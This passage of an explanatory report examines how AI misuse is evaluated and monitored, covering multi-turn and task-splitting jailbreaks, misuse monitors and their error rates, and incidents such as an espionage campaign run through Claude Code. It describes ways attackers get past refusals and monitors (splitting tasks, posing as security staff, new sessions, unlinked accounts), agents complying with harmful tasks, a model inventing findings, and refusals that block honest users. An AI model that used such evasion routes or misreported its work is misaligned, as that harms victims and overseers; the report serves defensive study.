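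### How many attempts the first success takes

A single test run also doesn't show what happens when a misuser keeps trying. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built STING, an automated attacker that pursues an AgentHarm goal over several messages. It could attempt each task up to ten times, with up to ten turns per attempt. For comparison, the researchers gave the agents the original AgentHarm requests as single prompts.

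| Agent's model | Harm score, single prompt | Harm score, multi-turn (best of up to ten attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

The comparison favours the multi-turn attack, because the second column takes the best of several attempts while the first allows only one. In the original AgentHarm study, taking the best of five runs of the same prompt instead of the average raised jailbroken models' scores by 13 to 23 points. That is as large as the multi-turn gains for three of the five agents here. The gains for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2, at 38 and 31 points, are harder to explain by repetition. A fair test would have given the single prompts ten attempts as well.

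The more useful contribution is a measure of how soon the attacker succeeds. Let D(*s*) be the share of tasks on which at least one of the first *s* attempts has succeeded. With a limit of ten attempts, the measure is the sum

D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10).

Suppose that attacks on two agents each succeed on 60% of tasks within ten attempts. If every success comes on the first attempt for one agent and on the tenth for the other, the sums are 6 and 0.6. An ordinary attack success rate would be 60% for both, although a misuser needs many more attempts to succeed with the second agent.

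By this measure, Qwen3-Next complied most readily and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least readily. Talokar and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when a language model judged that the agent had completed every phase of the attacker's plan. This sometimes gave a different result from AgentHarm's own checks, because an agent could satisfy the plan with a written answer without using the tools those checks require.

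Counting attempts brings a test closer to measuring the money and labour a criminal would need, but attempts vary in how much of each they take. Ten attempts by an automated attacker might cost very little, while ten by hand could take an afternoon. The money and labour needed per victim also depend on whether the criminal has to start again each time. If the same approach works on the next thousand people, even a long search for the first success adds almost nothing per victim.

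### Why the results do not measure uplift

Neither DecompBench nor STING includes a group of people who attempt the same tasks with ordinary tools, so their results don't show how much the agent added. Many of the split steps in DecompBench are routine office or database work, and a person who already had access to the company's systems and knew the plan might do them quickly by hand. The agents weren't especially fast, either. A full run of the 253 split tasks took about 36 hours, or eight and a half minutes each, including time to reset the environment.

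The planning also came from outside the agent. How much this matters depends on how often someone can reuse a plan. Suppose that planning an operation takes 30 minutes and carrying it out by hand takes 20 minutes per target. For a single target, as in an attack on one particular company, an agent that carries out every step without errors cuts the human work from 50 minutes to 30. For 100 similar targets, as in mass fraud, the agent cuts the work from about 34 hours to the same 30 minutes. DecompBench measures whether an agent can carry out the steps once. The larger saving requires this ability, but success on the benchmark doesn't show that an agent would achieve that saving.

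The baseline should also include other models, as Brown and colleagues propose. Qwen3-Coder-30B comes closest to a weak, compliant model in the split condition, since anyone can download it and it refused almost nothing. GPT-5-mini adds 36 percentage points to Qwen's score of 32.0%, while Claude Opus 5 adds only 11. The Llama model without safety training would have been a useful second comparison, but it was given only the whole tasks, so its score of zero doesn't show that a weak model would be useless to someone who supplied the plan.

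### What refusal tests are still good for

Some people ask openly for harmful help, and tests that send openly harmful requests measure how well a model resists them. Six of the DecompBench agents refused about nine in ten whole tasks or more and completed almost none. Anyone who wanted their help had to bring a plan, which takes knowledge and time that the least skilled offenders may not have. Refusals can therefore limit capability uplift for novices even when they do little to slow an organised group. Refusal tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. A full run of AgentHarm's public tasks on GPT-4o cost between $1 and $4 in 2024, so a developer could check every new version of a model for a sudden loss of safeguards.

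Training models to refuse the individual steps as well would be a poor remedy, because most users who request those steps are doing legitimate work. Even detectors that judge whole requests produce false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested two language models as detectors that read only the user's instruction, and these flagged 9% and 11% of harmless phone tasks. At those rates, someone who gave an agent ten ordinary jobs a day would have about one blocked. Steps taken out of context would be even harder to classify.

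Extra caution can hurt honest users. Yildirim added a short personal introduction to AgentHarm tasks, in which the user mentioned a mental health condition. Refusals tended to rise on both harmful and harmless tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's score on the harmless ones fell from 59.5% to 44.6%.

Some safeguards reduce harm with less effect on harmless tasks. Talokar and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next a general safety instruction, which reduced its harm score under the multi-turn attack by 39% in English and lowered its score on harmless tasks by about 6%. A filter that checked each incoming message for attacks reduced the harm score by only 4%. Both safeguards work within a single conversation, so they would have little to detect if a misuser started a new conversation for every step, unless the provider also compared requests across the user's whole history.

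## Can evaluation cover harm that appears only across many requests?

A safeguard that compares requests across a user's history has to be tested on sequences of requests rather than single ones. The unit of evaluation can be a conversation, an account or a campaign, which is everything one person or group does towards the same harmful end, through any number of accounts. One message in a romance scam looks like friendly chat. An account that has the same friendly chat with 300 strangers looks odd, and five such accounts that all steer people to the same investment website look like fraud.

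The usual safeguard is a monitor, a separate system that reads what users ask and what the model does and flags suspected misuse. A stateful monitor also keeps a record of earlier requests.

### What a test of monitoring needs

A useful test includes sequences of requests from both criminals and legitimate users, some of whose work resembles the criminals'. Without the legitimate users, a monitor that flagged everybody would get a perfect score. The test also needs a time limit and a measure of the harm done before detection, because catching a fraudster after the last victim has paid doesn't prevent any of those losses.

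Take the automated fraud from the earlier invented example, with its 48 victims in 40 hours. If a monitor catches a share *r* of such operations, each after *d* hours, then

expected victims per operation = *r* × 1.2 × *d* + (1 − *r*) × 48.

A monitor that catches 90% of operations after 20 hours leaves 26 victims on average, while one that catches 70% after two hours leaves 16. The second monitor prevents more harm even though it misses three times as many operations, which the detection rate alone would not show.

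### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses around the uplift standard described earlier. The benchmark measures how much a guarded model helps a misuser and how easily a provider could detect the misuse.

For the first purpose, they needed questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak, compliant models get wrong. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of dangerous knowledge, into 4,800 questions that were more harmful. They kept the 4,042 for which several strong, compliant models agreed on the answer and, of those, the 1,227 that Anthropic's safety-trained models refused. They then dropped every question that weak models could answer in more than one of five runs. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

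Each correct answer counts as a completed malicious task. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as random guessing. GPT-5 did worse than guessing when asked directly, getting 1.3% right, because it refused nearly everything. It got 50.6% right when the attacker split each question into harmless-looking parts.

The size of this uplift depends heavily on the choice of weak model. Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 to settle the correct answers, and the first two are open-weight. Because of how the researchers selected the questions, an attacker using either open-weight model would get nearly every question right, and GPT-5 would add almost nothing.

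The detectability test compared parts of the harmful questions with parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer without objection. Because the harmless questions are also about biology, they are harder to tell from the harmful ones than everyday requests, such as those for recipes, would be. The score is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter scored 0.60 on single parts of split questions, and 0.76 after training on examples from the benchmark.

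The stateful version stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and a language model judges them together. With histories of 10 to 400 requests, this memory raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the much larger Llama-3-70B. All the detectors gave more false alarms when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

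Memory clearly helps, at least with a capable model to interpret it. But these scores measure how well a detector separates two kinds of user, not how much the attacker had learned before being flagged. A memory of the most suspicious requests may also do little against fraud. In romance-baiting, for example, even the 30 most suspicious would all be friendly messages. A monitor would need other evidence to detect that kind of scam, such as how many people an account talks to.

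### Monitoring an agent step by step

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured when monitors detect misuse. They assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts. In each harmful one, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. For split tasks, they had 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless counterparts. They tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts.

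On split tasks, most set-ups flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful transcripts, but those that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often while the agent was still preparing.

An early flag still stops the harm, and a monitor that flags too freely already scores lower on the harmless transcripts, so flagging early isn't necessarily a failure. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that all but one followed some harmful content. However, a human reviewer who opens the case at that point may see too little to justify a ban.

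With most of the models tested, the action-based monitoring set-ups also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as errors because no harm followed. A provider that keeps a record of each account might disagree, because a user who is refused help with a fraud may well ask again.

A single open-weight model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated every tool, so the results may not carry over to real traffic, which is messier.

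### Monitoring across accounts

Some campaigns leave little evidence in any one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such cases and tests it on cybersecurity tasks divided among many accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reviews its requests together. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

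The researchers mixed the attacks into harmless traffic at two ratios and compared their monitor with one that judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor judges | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Groups across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
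| 100 | Groups across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With more sensitive settings at the higher ratio, the cross-account monitor caught 85% of campaigns while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before detection. At the 99th percentile, which describes the slowest detections, the attacker completed 37 steps under the ordinary monitor and 25 under the cross-account one, though even 25 steps could be most of an attack. Part of that gap comes from campaigns the ordinary monitor never caught, which the researchers counted at their full length.

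In a separate exercise, six testers spent two months trying to defeat the monitor and made more than 100,000 attempts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attacks. This is mildly encouraging for detecting mass fraud, where automation helps by repeating one procedure on thousands of people. But the tests did not include any fraud, and repetition alone may not identify it, since a shop's customer-service agent also holds thousands of similar conversations.

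Results without account information vary widely. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that links requests only by their apparent purpose. It caught more than 76% of malicious goals and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports much weaker results for ten defences when a provider can't link the accounts involved. None stopped split tasks while blocking at most 1% of the legitimate requests that resembled parts of an attack.

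The choice of legitimate requests probably explains much of the difference. TwinGate's came largely from general collections of instructions, while the later study used requests for the same functions the attackers needed. A detector can score very well in a test only because the legitimate requests are easy to recognise.

AI companies do find coordinated misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite a 2025 campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several clusters of data theft and extortion whose operators had their own tools and ways of working. The investigators concluded from the clusters' shared methods and aims that all of them belonged to one operation.

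In the same operation, an attacker stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that keeps one history per account would have mixed the attacker's requests with the victim's, and an automatic ban would have cut off both. An account therefore doesn't always correspond to one person, even when nobody has opened a second one.

These reports can't show how well the monitoring works overall, because nobody knows how many campaigns Anthropic missed. The company also says it chose notable cases, not typical ones. A company could roughly estimate how well its monitoring works by having testers run harmless imitation campaigns on its live service and counting how many its investigators find.

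### Why most flagged accounts belong to innocent people

Criminals are rare among the users of a popular AI service, and this limits what even a good monitor can do. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is criminal, and that a monitor catches 90% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In general,

share of flagged accounts that are criminal = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

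where *p* is the share of all accounts that are criminal, *r* the share of criminal accounts that the monitor catches and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Here the result is about 0.9%. The table applies the same rates to a million accounts and adds a second review, which again recognises 90% of the criminals it sees.

| Invented example | Criminal accounts | Innocent accounts | Share criminal |
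|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by a review that wrongly confirms 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Confirmed by a review that wrongly confirms 0.1% | 81 | 10 | 89% |

If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would shut out 111 innocent users for each criminal. The second review greatly lowers that ratio but misses nine more criminals. A review with a 1% error rate would still lead to bans for more innocent users than criminals.

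The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but both may wrongly flag the same security researcher or novelist writing about fraud. If the review wrongly confirms 10% of the innocent accounts it receives, only 7.5% of the confirmed accounts are criminal. The review therefore needs evidence that the monitor did not use, such as payment details, complaints from victims or links to known fraudulent websites.

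Reviewing the 10,089 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would also take about 1,700 hours. A language model could do a first pass, and the provider could respond to weaker evidence with milder measures than a ban, such as limiting how fast an account can send messages. A temporary limit does little harm to an innocent user, but could greatly reduce the number of people a fraud reaches before someone reviews the case.

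The published error rates are also too high for automatic bans. If TwinGate's figures applied to accounts, it would flag 76 criminals and about 2,000 innocent users per million, so under 4% of its flags would be correct. The 10% false-positive rate allowed in Pramod and colleagues' test would mean wrongly flagging about 100,000 accounts per million.

Automation may raise the share of flags that are correct, because it makes criminals heavy users. Suppose 1% of accounts contact hundreds of people a day, and all 100 criminals are among them. In this group, one account in 100 is criminal, and 48% of the monitor's flags would be correct before any review. This assumes the monitor is equally accurate with heavy users, many of whom would be businesses running their own agents.

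### What a provider cannot see

A campaign may involve several providers, each of which sees only part of it. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Such sharing can help other providers recognise an operation, but only after someone has found it.

Stronger identity checks would make accounts easier to link, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that such checks reduce access and privacy. Some legitimate users can't or won't prove who they are. If a company keeps longer records and compares accounts, it also examines far more of what innocent people write. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism for this reason.

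Some designs reduce the intrusion. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes first looking for unusual patterns in total activity, without account names, and only then checking which accounts repeatedly took part in the unusual periods. Neither an unusual total nor a frequently active account counts as evidence of coordination by itself.

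The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that monitoring and bans require control over access. Developers therefore cannot apply them to every copy of an open-weight model. A company that hosts the model can still monitor its own customers, but a criminal can avoid this monitoring by running a private copy.

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came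 out in November.

The gap in hacking ability is somewhat larger. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model on their index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

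GLM-5.3 is also easy to misuse without retraining. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

Monitoring by the leading companies may delay unsupervised misuse by a few months for tasks that only the newest models can do. It offers much less protection against frauds that older models can already run. The mid-sized open models that Francis, Bright and Gallacher tested carried out simulated romance scams without refusing, so a criminal who lost access to a better model could switch to one of them.

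An evaluation of how much harm a monitor prevents should subtract the harm the criminal could still do after switching to another model. Suppose an automated fraud operation finds 48 victims with a closed model and would find 40 with an open-weight one. A monitor that stops the operation on the closed model at the start protects eight people, plus however many the fraudster would have found in the time it takes to switch, rather than all 48.

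## What do real cases show about the effect of automation?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of an automated attack. It covers the campaign mentioned earlier, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets, about 30 in all, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers' system divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of the coding agent Claude Code.

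### How much of the espionage campaign ran by itself

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, broke in, collected login details, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and documented the results. People chose the targets and got the model to cooperate by posing as staff of legitimate security firms. They also approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of data to take. This is the third rung on the ladder of help described earlier, since people were still checking the agent's work.

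In one example from the report, the model spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on the task. In another, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. An operator could therefore supervise several intrusions at once, and the group did attack many targets in parallel.

None of these figures measures uplift, because the report doesn't estimate how long a human team would have needed. If the model had replaced 80% to 90% of such a team's labour, output per worker could have risen at most five- to tenfold. But Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. That pace rules out a person typing each request, but it is weak evidence of how much labour was saved. Hackers have long used programs that scan networks automatically,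 and this group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. The saving would be smaller when measured against a team that already had those tools.

The model's errors reduced the saving further. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If an intrusion needs 30 minutes of supervision and another hour of checking, the operator can handle only a third as many intrusions as with supervision alone. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but any time spent checking their results still has to be counted.

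Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins and didn't explain in its report why the other attempts failed. Some may have ended early, because Anthropic was banning accounts throughout its ten-day investigation.

The case is better evidence of throughput uplift than of capability uplift, because the attackers were well funded and professionally organised and could presumably have broken into networks without Claude. Anthropic says that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out similar attacks, but a campaign by a state-sponsored group can't confirm that prediction.

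The campaign confirms that splitting a task into parts works outside the laboratory. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its sustained activity, which a test of single requests would not have included.

### Which stages other attackers automated

People still closely directed an earlier set of intrusions, which Anthropic identified in June 2025. In several later cases, people delegated more of the work. The table compares the espionage campaign with an attack in Argentina and two cases mentioned earlier, the theft of cloud credentials and the dating scams.

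| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Most work from scouting to data theft | Chose targets, approved main steps | Anthropic's records of its own model |
| Theft of cloud credentials, reported 2026 | Compromised thousands of credentials, fixed its own problems | Apparently broke in and set up the agents | Google's account, reported in the press |
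| Attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, reported 2026 | Found and exploited a weakness | Chose the target, gave basic instructions | Conference talk by a security analyst, reported by CyberScoop |
| Dating scams, reported 2026 | Talked to victims | Stepped in briefly to seem authentic | Anthropic's account, reported in the press |

The Argentine case comes from CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that the attacker gave the agent rudimentary instructions, and that after 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. According to Loui, many use older models with weak safeguards, and if a model refuses, they can quickly start a new session and try again.

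One successful attack can't show how often this approach works. Analysts tend to choose striking examples for talks, and Loui gives no count of similar attempts that failed.

People were still involved in all four cases, mainly to choose targets, set up the system or handle the most important moments. The FBI described the same division of work more widely in a December warning. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of it, *FBI* (2026), the tools automate everything from scouting to data theft, while people choose the targets and supervise.

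Some extortion gangs may already be limited by the work they still do by hand. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that hackers are launching so many AI-based attacks that they are too busy to collect ransoms. Criminals' accounts of their own workload aren't reliable, but this is what one would expect if a gang automated its break-ins and still negotiated by hand. Doubling the number of break-ins would then bring in little extra ransom money, but every victim would still have to repair the damage.

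Developers' reports also leave out much of the most relevant misuse, because a company such as Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers are combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. A developer may see the resold use only as traffic from a reseller.

### The rise in attacks in late 2026

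Official warnings and breach counts cover more attackers than any one developer can see. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop reports that the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that the tools give a typical attacker "no new capability".

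That describes throughput uplift, at least for people who were already attackers. The agency's judgement is about the weaknesses and the tools, so a beginner who could never have used those tools by hand might still gain a new capability from an agent that runs them.

The warning also describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks, not in attacks overall. If existing gangs switched from manual methods to agents, AI-assisted attacks would rise even if the total stayed the same. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) provides a rough baseline for the UK total, reporting that the rate of nationally significant incidents had held fairly steady between October 2025 and the NCSC's 2026 conference.

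Japan has published the most detailed counts. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The table uses the commission's summary of reports that involved unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
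| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's and nine times the spring average. There were also more very large breaches in those 16 days than in the previous six months combined.

But one attack can produce several reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same event, as the Personal Information Protection Commission notes. An attack on a cloud provider can also lead to reports from many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on a single information service that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to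 mid-October (2,094).

The same article cites a private survey that found 237 breach cases in Japan in all of November. The survey and the regulator cover different periods and probably define a case differently, so the figures don't show that attacks fell, but they do show how much the size of the rise depends on what counts as a case. The regulator's figures are also preliminary and leave out finance and telecoms.

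The link to AI is weaker still. The regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. It also explains that companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. Some of the October reports may therefore concern break-ins from earlier months.

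Other countries also saw a rise in October, though apparently a smaller one. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to attacks, insure against them or provide technology (Satter, 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*). Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. The head of Sygnia, an Israeli response company, said it had turned away as many victims on 29 October as from January to June.

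Sygnia's figure is a poor guide to the growth in attacks, because a company turns clients away only when it is full. If it can handle 20 cases a month, a rise from 21 to 30 requests increases the number it rejects from one to ten. The shortage of help could still make each attack more harmful, since a victim who can't find a response team may take longer to recover.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting organisations worldwide, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that another US agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's warning supports the view that the problem is international, but it gave no count of incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how fast the problem is growing.

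### More software flaws, but how much more harm?

AI has also increased the number of known software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. The damage wouldn't necessarily double, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. The share for 2026 could also rise later, as attackers start using flaws that researchers have only just found.

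The months before the autumn rise provide better evidence that harm need not keep pace with the discovery of software flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of 3 November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Defenders use the same discoveries to repair their systems, so some of the extra flaws never become useful to criminals.

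Three weeks later, the NCSC warned of a marked rise in attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, since attacks could rise markedly and still be far fewer than the flaws. But the earlier calm may also have been partly because attackers took time to adopt the new tools and officials took time to learn what had happened.

### Automation, cheaper access or new offenders

Even an accurate count of AI-assisted attacks would not show what automation added. Suppose 100 gangs each carry out ten successful attacks in one month, and the total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 the next. Each gang may have automated its work and doubled its output, or 100 new gangs may have started, each as productive as the old ones. Cheaper models could cause either change. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many people worked on the attacks and for how many hours.

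Incident counts also leave out most failures. If agents let a gang try ten times as many companies but each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed, the number of breaches stays the same while defenders face ten times as many attempts. The espionage campaign is unusually informative because Anthropic could see both the approximate number of targets and the confirmed successes, whereas a regulator mostly hears about attacks that worked.

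Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI at all, because they usually work from traces on the victim's systems. Speed and persistence suggest an AI agent, but ordinary attack software is fast and persistent too. Someone who used a chatbot to prepare a careful attack, meanwhile, might leave no sign of having done so. Officials and journalists may also become quicker to label attacks as AI-driven once they expect such attacks.

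The rise coincided with the spread of a free, open-source AI program for testing network security. ThreatRoundup reports that criminals began to abuse it within weeks of its release in July. Researchers found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, though not all belong to attackers. About 90% first appeared after 8 October, when the program disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. The timing suggests that easy access contributed to the rise, but the program also automates attacks, so we can't separate the effect of access from the effect of automation. New weaknesses also became public in the same weeks. Satter reports that on 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Anyone who learned of those flaws could try to exploit them with or without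 an agent.

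## How do threat models turn test results into estimates of harm?

Incidents can be counted only after the damage is done, and the counts rarely show how much automation contributed. Analysts use threat models to try to estimate the harm in advance. They set out who might attack, which steps an attack needs and how much harm a successful attack would do, then estimate how an AI system would change each of these. Test results are part of the evidence, but there is no obvious way to convert "the model solved 11 of 50 tasks" into a number of attacks or a dollar loss. Most of the disagreement is about how to do that conversion.

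### From 12,000 cases to a list of bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide the work into four stages. They began with over 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. They used these and other incident records to choose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a website with traffic) and attacks through previously unknown software flaws. They favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They compare the set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, because they want to track how AI changes the price of a typical attack.

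In the second stage, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. The experts gave the days of work and other expenses for each phase, and the researchers valued the work at $500,000 a year. Any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost counted as a bottleneck. On average, preparing the attack tools took 36% of the total and gathering information about the target took 19%. With those shares, an AI that made preparing the tools free would let the same budget pay for 1.6 times as many attacks. If it made gathering information free as well, the budget would pay for 2.2 times as many.

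These were all high-impact attacks, so everyday fraud may have different bottlenecks. A gang can pay for its tools once, but it has to contact every victim. Suppose the tools cost $200,000 and each target costs another $20. The tools would make up almost the entire cost of attacking one target but only 9% of the cost of attacking 100,000, at which point they would no longer count as a bottleneck.

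In the third stage, researchers design tests of how much AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the AI takes compared with people using ordinary tools, how reliable it is, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. The fourth stage combines the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

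Their published results fall short of this plan. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, with a limit of 30 commands each, and reported the number solved and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, but no numerical cost score. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It often made simple typing errors in its commands or got stuck repeating small variations of a failed idea. These scores date from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

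The framework separates capability uplift from throughput uplift, which require different evidence. For capability uplift, one solved task that used to need an expert can be an important warning. For throughput uplift, the relevant evidence is the cost of doing an easy task for the thousandth time. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not enable breakthroughs. The low solve rate on hard challenges supports their conclusion about breakthroughs, but the claim about speed and scale has less support because they published no times or costs.

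### The newest results from cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to work through from beginning to end, so it tests whether the agent can connect the steps as well as carry them out. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small company with poor defences. A later version of Mythos raised the completion rate from three runs in ten to six, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the simulation's 32 steps were independent and equally hard, this increase would require success per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

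In December, AISI published results from a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The agents' goal was to gain administrative control of part of the network without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

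| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, and 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. But the results leave little doubt that an agent can now connect all the stages of an intrusion by itself, at least under these conditions.

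The range results don't measure uplift, because no human team attempted the range and, as Zorz notes, AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker. Thesis9 points out that some press coverage compared the time it took to build the test, five months, with the time the fastest run took to pass it, five hours.

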